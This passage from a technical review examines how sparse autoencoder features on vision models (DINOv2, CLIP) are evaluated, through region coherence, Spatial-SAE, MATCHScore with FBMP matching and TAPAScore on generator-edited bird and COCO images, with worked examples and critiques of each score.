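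After discarding unlabelled patches and those on boundaries, one subtracts each feature's average strength over the image and takes the cosine similarity of every pair of codes. Let $s_{\text{within}}(\delta)$ be the average for pairs in the same segment at distance $\delta$, and $s_{\text{between}}(\delta)$ the average for pairs in different segments. Then

$$\text{Region coherence} = \frac{100}{|\Delta|}\sum_{\delta \in \Delta}\big[s_{\text{within}}(\delta) - s_{\text{between}}(\delta)\big],$$

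where $\Delta$ contains the distances at which both kinds of pair occur.

As an example, an image is divided into a grid of patches with two rows and four columns. The left half is grass and the right half is sky. Each patch activates one feature at strength 1. Two patches in the same segment are one step apart if they are direct neighbours and two steps apart if they are diagonal. The table compares three ways of coding the image, with letters for the active features.

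| Code | Top row | Bottom row | Difference at one step | Difference at two steps | Region coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per region | G G S S | G G S S | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 200 |
| Checkerboard | A B C D | B A D C | −⅓ − (−⅓) = 0 | 1 − (−⅓) = 1.33 | 67 |
| Solid strips | A B C D | A B C D | ⅓ − (−⅓) = 0.67 | −⅓ − (−⅓) = 0 | 33 |

The value −⅓ comes from subtracting the averages. Each of the four features fires on a quarter of the patches, so a patch with feature A gets the code (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) and one with feature B gets (−¼, ¾, −¼, −¼). The cosine between these two codes is −⅓.

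The checkerboard rightly loses most of the score, but the strips score even lower, although each of their features covers a solid, connected area. Region coherence therefore measures whether a segment's patches share features, which differs slightly from whether each feature's map is connected. A hen coded by one solid feature for the head and another for the body would also lose points, because the mask covers the whole hen.

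The example also shows that scores can exceed 100. With five regions of equal size, each with its own feature, a perfect code would score 125.

### Fine patterns and blinded ratings

Fragmented maps change abruptly from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues measure this by splitting each map into patterns of different frequencies on the patch grid, from those that vary gradually across the image to those that flip from one patch to the next. They compute the fraction of energy (squared weight) at each frequency for the codes and for the masks, then take the base-2 logarithm of the codes' share divided by the masks' share. Zero means that the two agree. Standard SAEs have too little energy at the lowest frequencies and too much at high ones, where their share is more than four times that of the masks (a logarithm above 2). The ratios are nearly the same for all four types of SAE tested.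 Some of the excess could come from variation in a feature's strength inside an object rather than from gaps in its coverage, since the masks contain only zeros and ones.

In the last test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that accepts images, rated each SAE's best feature for each class. It received the seven images with the highest total activation for that feature, each beside a copy with the active region highlighted. Haiku wrote a short description, then gave two scores from 1 to 10. Monosemanticity is how consistently the highlighted regions show one concept, and map quality is how completely and tightly they cover it. The panels did not reveal the class or the type of SAE. Haiku rated each map against the concept it had inferred, so a feature could get full marks for a concept other than the one in the mask.

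### An SAE trained to respect neighbours

Spatial-SAE, the alternative that Mencattini and colleagues propose, splits each patch's code into two parts with separate atoms. The smooth part $s_i$ describes what a patch shares with its surroundings, and the encoder estimates it from the 12 nearest patches without seeing the patch itself. The local part $r_i$ explains what remains, such as a thin pole in front of a wall. The loss gains a term that, apart from constant factors, is

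$$\gamma\Big[\sum_{i \sim j}\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2 + \Big(\kappa\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2 - \sum_{i \sim j}\lVert r_i - r_j\rVert^2\Big)\Big],$$

where $i \sim j$ runs over pairs of nearby patches, $\gamma$ sets the strength, and $\kappa$ is large enough to keep the second part from becoming negative. On a row of four patches where only direct neighbours count, a smooth feature with strengths 1, 1, 0, 0 costs 1 and one with strengths 1, 0, 1, 0 costs 3, though the two are equally sparse. The local part has the opposite preference. In the TopK version, 14 of the 16 active features at each patch are smooth and two are local.

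### Synthetic results and an unequal comparison

To test recovery of known concepts, Mencattini and colleagues added a 16 × 16 patch grid to SynthSAEBench's approach. Some concepts spread over smooth blobs, and others appear in small packets. For each type of concept, they compared Spatial-SAE with a standard SAE 300 times, using five seeds for each of 60 generator settings. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE did better. Polysemanticity here measures how much the learned atoms mix the true concepts.

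| Measure | TopK and BatchTopK | ReLU | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 100% | 85.7% | 98.7% |
| Polysemanticity | 100% | 87.7% | 96.0% |
| F1 | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Variance explained | 0% | 0% | 100% |

JumpReLU is the exception because it improved both reconstruction and recovery. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that a spatial prior need not worsen reconstruction if the type of SAE suits it.

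These win rates overstate the value of the prior because the two SAEs received different data. According to the appendix, Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of each activation separately, while the standard SAE received only their sum. A TopK version with the separate parts but without the smoothness term already beat the standard SAE on the three recovery measures in 98% to 99% of 159 settings. Adding the term at the strength used for the table improved MCC in 83% of the settings, polysemanticity in 80% and F1 in 85%. At three times that strength, the figures fell to 64%, 64% and 79%. The prior helps, but the near-perfect win rates come mostly from giving Spatial-SAE the separate parts, which no real vision model provides.

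### Results on DINOv2

On photographs, Spatial-SAE has to learn the two parts itself. Mencattini and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on DINOv2's patch vectors from ADE20K, with 3,072 features and about 16 active per patch. The table gives averages over five seeds, with the standard SAE before the arrow and Spatial-SAE after it.

| Type of SAE | Normalised F1 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
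| TopK | 57.5 → 65.4 | 70.4% → 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 → 60.3 | 69.2% → 52.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5 → 55.5 | 53.7% → 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 → 56.7 | 52.2% → 41.4% |

Region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9 for TopK and also improved for the other three types, as did both of Haiku's ratings. Reconstruction got worse for all four types, so JumpReLU did not repeat its success on synthetic data.

Mencattini and colleagues accept this loss in reconstruction accuracy because, as *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* argues, the dictionary with the lowest error can be polysemantic. They also point out that the loss is larger at high spatial frequencies, where the standard SAE's fraction of variance explained is higher by 0.37, compared with 0.11 at low frequencies.

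The paper's table of sparsity settings allows a stricter comparison, at roughly equal reconstruction. A TopK Spatial-SAE needs 256 active features to explain 69.1% of the variance, and its normalised F1 is then 57.3, about the same as the 57.5 of a standard TopK SAE that explains 70.4% with 16 active features. With JumpReLU, Spatial-SAE leads by about two points when both explain 67% of the variance, but with ReLU it trails by four points when both explain 66%. Still, making a standard SAE sparser isn't enough to match Spatial-SAE's best scores. The standard TopK SAE peaks at 58.0 across all the settings tested, while Spatial-SAE reaches 67.0. Spatial-SAE is therefore useful for finding features that match regions, but much less suitable when the code has to stand in for the model's activations.

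This trade-off may not be inevitable. Liao and colleagues group the patches of each image into regions, using the model's attention and the patches' positions, and penalise features that scatter over several regions. One part of their penalty sums the squares of a feature's strengths within each region, takes the square root, and adds the results across regions. A feature with strength 1 on 16 patches gets a penalty of 4 if all of them lie in one region and 16 if each lies in a different one. In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL, the average IoU between features and regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance. The two studies use different models and SAEs, so this doesn't show that the same penalty would avoid the trade-off on DINOv2. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) modifies the penalty by dividing by the size of the region before taking the root,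 so that a feature isn't penalised more for completely covering a large region than a small one.

### When the score rewards what training asked for

Spatial-SAE learns to give neighbouring patches similar codes, and region coherence is higher when codes within a segment are similar. Raising the strength of the smoothness term from 0.01 to 0.1 increased region coherence by a median of 16 points, while normalised F1 fell by 43. A code can therefore become highly coherent by blurring away the concepts, so region coherence alone is not evidence of better features.

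Normalised F1 is a safer measure because the training loss contains no masks, but it is not fully independent of that loss. Masks for lawns and ceilings are mostly large filled areas, so filling holes tends to raise the score. Mencattini and colleagues tested whether smoothing alone explains the gain by applying the smoothness term to an SAE with no separate local part. At the strength they chose for the final model, the two-part version had a normalised F1 about six points higher than this simpler SAE, although its region coherence was three points lower on average. With a stronger penalty, the simpler SAE reached a normalised F1 of 66.0, about the same as the final model, while explaining 41.9% of the variance. Smoothing alone can therefore produce a good part of the improvement, but reconstruction suffers more.

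Spatial-SAE's design, including the split between smooth and local features, was also tuned on ADE20K, which could favour it on that dataset. When it was trained on COCO-Stuff without further tuning, normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points and region coherence by 6.5 to 9.0, so tuning does not account for the whole effect.

Both experiments used DINOv2, and the choice of vision model may matter a great deal. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on five vision transformers and scored them on seven measures, including spatial coherence. The choice of vision model explained more than 60% of the variation in scores on five of the seven measures. SAEs trained on a Masked Autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images, had no spatial structure beyond chance, while those trained on the other four models had a lot. The benefit of a spatial prior, if any, could vary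 just as widely between vision models.

The ratings add some evidence because their scores don't depend on masks, but that evidence is limited. The rater, Haiku, is a model, and nobody checked its scores against human ones. Its instructions reserve the highest marks for map quality for regions that cover the object "completely and tightly", which favors filled shapes. The monosemanticity rating has no such preference and is more informative, but on COCO-Stuff it rose by only 0.14 to 0.73 points out of 10. The ratings also cover only one training seed and only the best feature for each class. On ADE20K, Mencattini and colleagues dropped 18 of the 150 classes because the best feature of one or both SAEs had an F1 of zero. Their confidence intervals reflect differences between classes, not between training runs or repeated ratings. Chanin found that several scores for language-model SAEs vary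 more than researchers assume when the same test is rerun on the same SAE. Haiku rated nearly every panel only once. Two panels were rated twice by mistake and received identical scores, which is reassuring but very weak evidence that the ratings are repeatable.

### Concepts that are not filled regions

Some features should have scattered or hollow maps. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and looked at which features help with different tasks. Segmentation relies on features that fire along the borders of objects. Classification uses "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere in an image except on the target object. An "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits has a rabbit-shaped hole in its map, and filling the hole would change the concept the feature represents.

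A smoothness penalty is also higher for an outline than for a filled shape. If the penalty counts pairs of direct neighbours of which only one is active, a feature that fills a square object of 8 × 8 patches has 32 such pairs for its 64 patches, or 0.5 per patch. A feature that traces only the outermost ring has 56 pairs for 28 patches, or 2 per patch. The outline's penalty per active patch is four times as high, although its map follows the object's edge perfectly. Its F1 against the mask of the whole object is 0.61.

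The local part of Spatial-SAE is meant for such cases, because its penalty favours contrast between neighbours. There is some evidence that it specialises as intended, since the standard SAE reconstructs better than the local part alone, but by a smaller margin at high frequencies, where edges and small details lie. However, only two of the 16 active features in the TopK version belong to the local part, which is few for a patch that contains several small details.

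The design of the synthetic data partly addresses the concern that the test was built to suit the method. Mencattini and colleagues deliberately did not draw the concepts from their own prior. They made the smooth concepts by blurring random noise and cutting off the low values, and the local ones by placing packets that fade with distance from a centre. But the data still consist of a smooth part and a local part, as Spatial-SAE assumes, and the packets occupy only alternate patches, a pattern that the local penalty favours. Concepts shaped like long outlines, or like an "Elsewhere" feature, would be a harder test.

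The photographs do not provide that test either, because the masks used for scoring cover whole objects and materials such as cars, walls and sky. Researchers could derive outlines from the same masks and compute normalised F1 against those, or use the part masks in PartImageNet. If Spatial-SAE matched whole objects better than a standard SAE but matched outlines and parts worse, its gain on ADE20K would partly reflect which concepts the annotators chose to mark.

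## Matching features to annotated attributes, and testing the match on edited images

Segmentation masks cover objects, materials and some parts, but not properties such as an orange back or a cone-shaped bill. Researchers need images labeled with attributes to study those properties, such as the CUB collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which has yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes of each bird. Klotz and colleagues use labels of this kind in two tests. First they look for a feature, or a small set of features, that fires on the same images as an attribute. Then they change the attribute in the image and check whether the matched features respond.

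### Matching with one feature or several

The SAEs in this framework train on one vector per image, the class token from the last layer of CLIP or DINOv2. Matching uses only whether a feature is active on an image, meaning its strength is above zero. This gives each feature a yes-or-no value per image, like each attribute, and F1 measures how well the two sets of values agree. The simplest method matches each attribute to the feature with the highest F1.

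If the SAE has split an attribute among several features, none of them will match it well alone. Klotz and colleagues therefore also build a set of up to three features for each attribute, using a method they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP).

1. List the images that have the attribute and on which no chosen feature fires. At the start, these are all the images with the attribute.
2. Find the feature that agrees best with this list.
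3. Count the set as active wherever at least one of its features fires, and compute its F1 against the complete attribute.
4. If the new feature raised F1, keep it and return to step 1. Otherwise drop it and stop.

Suppose that an attribute is present in images 1 to 4.

| | Fires on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Feature B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
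| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

FBMP picks feature A first, which leaves images 3 and 4 uncovered. Feature B matches these two images with an F1 of 0.80, and adding it raises the set's F1 from 0.67 to 0.89, so FBMP keeps it. The search then ends because no images remain to cover.

Step 2 can use a different measure of agreement. The recommended one is $F_{0.5}$, a version of

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

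that gives precision $P$ more weight than recall $R$. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature C that fires on images 1 to 7. Its F1 of 0.73 is higher than A's, so a search by F1 would pick C, find nothing left to cover, and finish at 0.73. By $F_{0.5}$, A scores 0.83 and C only 0.63, so the search picks A, then B, and reaches 0.89. Precision matters more because later features can fill gaps but can't remove a false alarm.

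The comparison in step 2 uses only the remaining images, so it penalizes a feature for firing correctly on images that the set already covers, as if these were false alarms. A good feature can therefore lose to one that makes real mistakes.

The final matching score averages the F1 of the sets $S_a$ over all $A$ attributes:

$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1\Big(y_a,\ \bigvee_{l \in S_a} z_l\Big),$$

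where $y_a$ holds the labels for attribute $a$, $z_l$ holds the yes-or-no answers of feature $l$, and $\bigvee$ means "or". The published formula has the sign for "and" instead. With "and", the set in the example would never fire, because A and B have no image in common, and its F1 would be 0. The algorithm uses "or", as does the later test on edited images. Sets built to overlap as little as possible also could not have beaten single features under "and", as they did in the experiments, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint.

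### Attributes that need "and"

However, some attributes require joining features with "and", and FBMP can't match these properly. One is "striped belly" when stripes and bellies have separate features, although Klotz and colleagues use this example to motivate the method. Suppose that images 1 to 4 show a striped belly, the stripes feature fires on images 1 to 6, and the belly feature fires on images 1 to 4 and 7 to 10. Joining the features with "or" covers all ten images and gives an F1 of 0.57, so FBMP would keep the stripes feature alone, which gives 0.80. Joining them with "and" would pick out exactly the right four images. FBMP does help when the attribute is split differently, with one feature firing on finches with striped bellies and another on sparrows with striped bellies.

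Weighted sums can express "and", since a threshold on the sum of two strengths can require both to be high. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compares dictionaries this way, by measuring how well non-negative combinations of the SAE's atoms approximate or contain the directions that a concept bottleneck model has learned from labels. (A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict the class.) This test would give credit for stripes plus belly. But it is easy to pass unless it limits the number of atoms in a combination. Once a dictionary has well over twice as many random atoms as there are dimensions, their non-negative combinations almost certainly include every direction.

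### Matches by luck

A larger dictionary has more chances of matching an attribute by luck. Suppose that four of ten images have an attribute and that each feature fires on four images picked at random. Each feature then has a 1 in 210 chance of matching the attribute perfectly. With 128 features, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 46%, and with 4,096 it is practically 100%. With thousands of images, a perfect match by luck is very unlikely, but the best of many random features still scores higher than the best of a few.

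Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained SAE's score from the raw score and call the result ΔMATCHScore. The untrained score rose steadily as the number of features increased from 128 to 4,096, for every combination of vision model and image collection. An untrained SAE's features still carry some information about the images, because their random directions are applied to real CLIP or DINOv2 vectors, and similar birds have similar vectors. Even without this information, the raw score would be above zero. The average CUB image has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so a feature that fired on every image would average up to 0.19.

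Subtracting the untrained SAE's score lowers the highest score a dictionary can get. If the untrained SAE scores 0.2 at a small size and 0.3 at a large one, a perfect dictionary gets 0.8 at the small size and 0.7 at the large one. Some of the decline in corrected scores for large dictionaries could therefore come from the correction itself. Dividing the corrected score by one minus the baseline would avoid this. The published baseline curves also come from a TopK SAE. If the same baseline is used for JumpReLU, the correction is less suitable because JumpReLU has no fixed number of active features.

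### Results on birds and everyday scenes

The second image collection, COCO, shows everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE at six sizes on each collection, with 32 active features per image in all types except JumpReLU. The table shows how the corrected matching score changed with size.

| SAE | CUB, with CLIP | CUB, with DINOv2 | COCO, with CLIP |
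|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Best at 512 | Level or rising at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Best at 256 | Level or rising at large sizes |
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Rises up to 2,048 | Levels off at about 512 to 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Rises to 4,096 | Levels off at about 2,048 |

Sets of features matched attributes better than single features did for every type of SAE, and $F_{0.5}$ usually gave the best sets. Choosing complementary features worked much better than taking the features with the highest individual scores. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO with sets of up to ten, FBMP scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for the ten best individual features. When sets could grow to 20 features, a TopK SAE needed at most five for half of the CUB attributes. Only a few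 attributes used more than ten, and Klotz and colleagues suggest that the SAE had not really learned these.

Scores were higher on COCO than on CUB, probably because a giraffe and an umbrella are easier to tell apart than two patterns on a bird's breast. An attribute's rarity also affects the match. For purple underparts, which very few CUB birds have, none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched set of features showed the attribute.

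The declines on CUB may be due more to the amount of data than to a general problem with large dictionaries. Each image supplies one vector, so a dictionary of 4,096 features had fewer than three training vectors per feature. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the reconstruction error on test images grew with dictionary size on CUB, which is a sign of overfitting, but fell on COCO. All the dictionaries are also small by the standards of this field. The best BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries on CUB have fewer features than CLIP's vectors have dimensions, which is at least 768.

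On CUB, every SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors. One reason may be that SAEs are trained to reconstruct vectors, not to classify them. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Interpretability* that the features that matter most for reconstructing a CLIP vector are not necessarily the most useful for classification. When they replaced the vectors of a smaller CLIP model with SAE reconstructions, its accuracy at naming CUB species fell from 51.8% to between 47.5% and 49.4% in three versions of the test, so most of the information about species survived. If the same holds for attributes, much of the information the probes use is still in the SAE code, but spread over more than three features.

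The comparison also slightly favours the probes, which have a cut-off fitted to each attribute, while every SAE feature has a cut-off of zero. Klotz and colleagues also tried a matching method that uses feature strengths. On COCO it was competitive with FBMP at small and medium sizes, but on CUB it scored barely better than the untrained baseline. They also argue for penalising a feature whose strength distinguishes several concepts, since it isn't monosemantic.

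### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute without responding to it. Many attributes in CUB are correlated with particular species, so a feature for cardinals will fire on many of the birds with red breasts. FBMP makes such matches more likely because it can combine features for three red-breasted species.

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) showed how serious this problem is for concept bottleneck models. They generated 38,400 images of birds from 33 species, each with one attribute that its species normally lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time, but the best of ten models did so only 45.7% of the time. Two of the others were about 96% accurate on ordinary CUB photographs, so they had mostly learned to identify the species and predict its usual attributes. The version of CLIP that Klotz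 and colleagues use also often missed the new attribute. When choosing the description that best fitted the image, it picked the new attribute 45.5% of the time and the species' usual one 26.8% of the time, where chance was 9.3%.

Bader and colleagues made images of new birds instead of altering existing photographs, so their collection has no pairs of original and edited images. Klotz and colleagues created two sets of matched pairs with Flux2, an image generator that can edit pictures.

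For synCUB, Flux2 was given a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph of another bird with the desired attribute. It was instructed to transfer that attribute while keeping the first bird's identity, pose and background. Each edit adds one attribute and removes another, as when a solid-coloured breast becomes spotted. For synCOCO, Flux2 removed all instances of one kind of object and left the rest of the scene, because adding objects would often have produced implausible pictures, such as a car where a table had been. The kind removed was the one with the fewest instances in the image or, if several tied, the one among them that covered the largest area.

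| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects changed | 43 | 79 |
| Pairs flagged by a classifier | 54% | 72% |

A ResNet-50 trained on the original labels checked the edits by classifying the changed attribute in both images, and flagged any pair where it got either one wrong. The classifier was not very reliable, with an F1 of 0.42 on the edited images of both sets, so four of the researchers reviewed its results. For synCOCO, they looked at every pair that ended up in the collection. They rejected 36% of the pairs that the classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object was still visible.

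For synCUB, Klotz and colleagues reviewed only the flagged pairs and removed 130 of them (8%). A later blind check of 300 pairs rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the others. Klotz and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty, but faulty pairs probably remain among the flagged ones too, because the first review removed a much smaller share than the blind check rejected. If the blind check is accurate, about 12% to 16% of the final synCUB pairs contain errors.

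### Scoring the response

The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features respond to these edits in the right direction. It uses the sets that FBMP found on the original photographs. Let $z(I)$ be 1 if at least one feature of the set $I$ fires on the original image and 0 if none does, and let $\hat z(I)$ be the same for the edited image. For each pair,

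$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \hat z(I_{\text{add}}) - z(I_{\text{add}}), \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \hat z(I_{\text{rem}}) - z(I_{\text{rem}}),$$

where $I_{\text{add}}$ is the set for the attribute that the edit adds and $I_{\text{rem}}$ the set for the one it removes. Each value is 1 if the set starts to fire, −1 if it stops, and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average of $\delta_{\text{add}}$ over all pairs minus the average of $\delta_{\text{rem}}$.

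Suppose that ten pairs change a bird's belly from solid to striped:

| Set | Starts firing | Stops firing | No change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly (added) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Solid belly (removed) | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.3 |

The TAPAScore is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, out of a maximum of 2. On synCOCO, where nothing is added, the first average is set to 0 and the maximum is 1, so scores from the two collections are not comparable.

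Mistakes on the original image limit the score. A set of features that misses a car can't stop firing when the car is removed. If the set detects 60% of the cars, its score for removing them can't exceed 0.6, even if it stops firing every time a detected car is removed. Similarly, a set that already fires on solid bellies can't start firing when the belly becomes striped. TAPAScore therefore partly measures recall and precision again, on a different selection of images. It also ignores changes in activation strength, so a feature whose activation drops from 5 to 0.1 counts as unchanged.

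A companion measure, Δstay, gives the share of cases in which a set for an unedited attribute activates or deactivates. It averaged 0.21 on synCUB and 0.12 on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but on synCUB about one in five sets changed when its attribute had not. Some of these changes are legitimate, because attributes can share a feature. If one feature for yellow belongs to the sets for both "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", changing the crown to yellow will activate both sets.

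### Where matching and response disagree

With CLIP, TAPAScore rose and fell with the matching score for BatchTopK and Matryoshka on birds. TopK's matching score on CUB improved up to 2,048 features, but its TAPAScore peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries therefore contained features that fired on the right birds for some reason other than the matched attribute. JumpReLU's TAPAScore stayed roughly level as long as it used sets of features.

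On COCO, both scores initially rose with dictionary size. Beyond about 512 to 1,024 features, TAPAScore fell for BatchTopK and TopK, but the matching score did not. For JumpReLU, TAPAScore fell only at 4,096 features. Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048 features but had lower TAPAScores overall than the other types.

Klotz and colleagues also correlated the two scores across all types and sizes. On synCUB the correlation was positive, and strongest for sets chosen by $F_{0.5}$. On synCOCO it was close to zero for sets and negative for single features. Choosing a dictionary by matching single features on COCO would therefore have tended to favor one that responded worse to edits.

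Context could explain the disagreement. One feature in a TopK SAE with 2,048 features matched the COCO label "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. Removing the ball from a tennis image leaves the court, the player and the racket, so such a feature will keep firing. A larger dictionary has room for more such features, for kitchens, streets and beaches, which the matching procedure can use to predict objects from their surroundings.

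The advice to use moderate dictionary sizes depends on the vision model. With DINOv2, TAPAScore declined much less at large sizes, and Matryoshka's score on synCUB was highest for the largest dictionaries. The number of active features also matters. In TopK SAEs with 1,024 features, TAPAScore peaked at 16 active features on synCUB and 32 on synCOCO, and the matching score fell when 64 or 128 were active.

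Even a high TAPAScore doesn't show that the vision model uses a feature. The test measures how the feature responds to changes in the image, but the feature might not influence the model's output. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) cites evidence from language models that features which activate strongly for a concept may fail to control it. *From Activation to Intervention* instead strengthens or suppresses a feature and reconstructs an image from the result. To test whether these images help explain the feature, it shows them to a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which must predict which of two new images activates the feature more. This method shows what the feature adds to a reconstruction, but not whether a classifier would change its answer.

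### Which scores detect an untrained SAE

A score meant to measure what an SAE has learned should be lower for an SAE that has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. They tested their own scores and three others. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures the similarity of a feature's images. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) uses a predictor trained to relate features to labelled attributes. CKNNA measures whether images that are close neighbours in CLIP's vectors stay close in the SAE's code.

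| Score | Untrained SAE compared with trained SAEs |
|---|---|
| TAPAScore | Near zero |
| MATCHScore, sets or single features | Clearly lower |
| FMS | Lower on COCO, little difference on CUB |
| MS | Little difference |
| CKNNA | Higher |

Random activations gave the same pattern, except that they lowered CKNNA too. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, so an untrained encoder can keep neighbours together without separating any concepts. This may help explain why CKNNA rose for the untrained SAE. Klotz and colleagues averaged MS over all features, though they acknowledge that its inventors did not design it to grade a whole SAE. CUB also contains only images of birds, so even random groups of them look fairly similar.

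Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, seem to contradict the result for MS, because a random baseline did score lower on their measure of monosemanticity. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans, using vectors from DINOv3, from the medical model BiomedParse, and from a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Their score for a feature multiplies two numbers, both computed from the ten images that activate it most:

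$$M = C \times S, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log 121}.$$

$C$ is the average IoU between the sets of organs visible in each pair of these images. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the organ counts, and 121 is the number of organ labels. If all ten images show only the liver, $M$ is 1. If all ten show the same eight organs, $C$ is still 1 but $S$ falls to 0.57, so a feature for a particular cross-section of the abdomen scores lower than an equally consistent feature for a single organ.

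Across 32 SAE configurations per model, the scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse, and from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random copy of BiomedParse. Every DINOv3 score was higher than every score for the random copy, but some configurations on the trained BiomedParse did no better than some on the untrained one.

Klotz and colleagues tested whether the SAE's training matters by applying an untrained SAE to a trained vision model, whereas Wesp and colleagues tested whether the vision model's training matters by training an SAE on vectors from an untrained one. An untrained vision model's vectors contain less information about organs. Classifiers that used the resulting SAE codes to recognise anatomy reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with about 0.91 for the original vectors of the trained models. The scores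 also differ, since MS relies on another model's measure of similarity and here averages over every feature, while $M$ uses organ labels and averages over the ten best features. The medical result therefore doesn't show that MS would detect an untrained SAE.

Wesp and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features each from DINOv3 and BiomedParse, and then pick the true description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features. They left the random copy out of this test, so it doesn't show that such descriptions would distinguish a random vision model from a trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that descriptions of SAE features can get surprisingly similar scores for random and trained transformers.

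An untrained SAE is also a weak baseline for MATCHScore and TAPAScore. In the language-model experiments of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with frozen random atoms but a trained encoder scored 0.69 when a probe used the single best feature for a concept, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. When the atoms could move slightly, the SAEs scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones, on a test that edits one fact about a subject and checks that others stay the same. These two tests resemble matching and TAPAScore fairly closely. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) built SAEs with random decoders for DINOv2 and SigLIP, which reconstruct the activations worse than trained SAEs despite using more active features. Comparing trained SAEs with SAEs like these on MATCHScore and TAPAScore would be a stricter check.

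### What else the generator may have changed

TAPAScore assumes that the images in each pair differ in only one attribute, but Flux2 may also have altered the lighting, the sharpness or the texture of the feathers. A feature that responds to such traces of editing would start firing on the edited image whichever attribute was changed. If that feature had been matched to "spotted breast", its response would raise the score even though the spots didn't cause it.

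The reference photographs in synCUB create a more specific risk. They come from the three species in which the attribute is most common, and FBMP may have matched the attribute to features for those same species. If Flux2 copies some of the reference bird's bill or head along with its spotted breast, the species features will fire, and TAPAScore will count this as a correct response. The score would then rise because of the matching error that the edited images should expose.

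Δstay partly controls for general drift, but it averages over all untouched attributes. The image lacks most of these, and a set that is correctly silent can't stop firing. For synCOCO, the relevant number is how often the sets for objects still in the picture stop firing, which could be well above 0.12. A direct control would be to have Flux2 redraw each photograph without changing any attribute, or to remove a patch of background as large as the object, and then subtract the response to this control edit.

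Researchers could also measure how much each edit changed overall. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) does this for images edited to change a classifier's decision. It takes the difference $\Delta$ between the vectors that a separate encoder gives the two images, and computes

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert\Delta\rVert_1 / \lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1},$$

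where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The result is 1 if only one coordinate changes and 0 if all change by the same amount. With four coordinates, a difference of (3, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.74. Such a score could help to find suspicious synCUB pairs without relying on the weak classifier. But a coordinate of an encoder rarely stands for one concept, so a clean edit may still change many of them.

### The right colour in the wrong place

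Attributes in CUB often specify a location, but matching can't check the location when the SAE is trained on class tokens. For the attribute "orange upperparts", Klotz and colleagues looked at the four images that most strongly activated the matched set of a TopK SAE with 256 features. All four birds were orange, but three had the colour on their underparts, so the set was responding to orange birds rather than orange upperparts.

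Editing doesn't necessarily reveal this mistake. If Flux2 turns a brown back orange, a general feature for orange starts firing and gets full credit. The mistake would show only if Flux2 turned the belly orange and the set for orange upperparts responded. Δstay includes such cases, but it mixes them with hundreds of unrelated attributes, such as leg colour and bill shape. Reporting Δstay separately for attributes that share a colour or pattern but differ in location would show how often features respond to the colour or pattern regardless of body part. This would need no new images where synCUB already contains the right edits.

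## What human labels can and cannot settle

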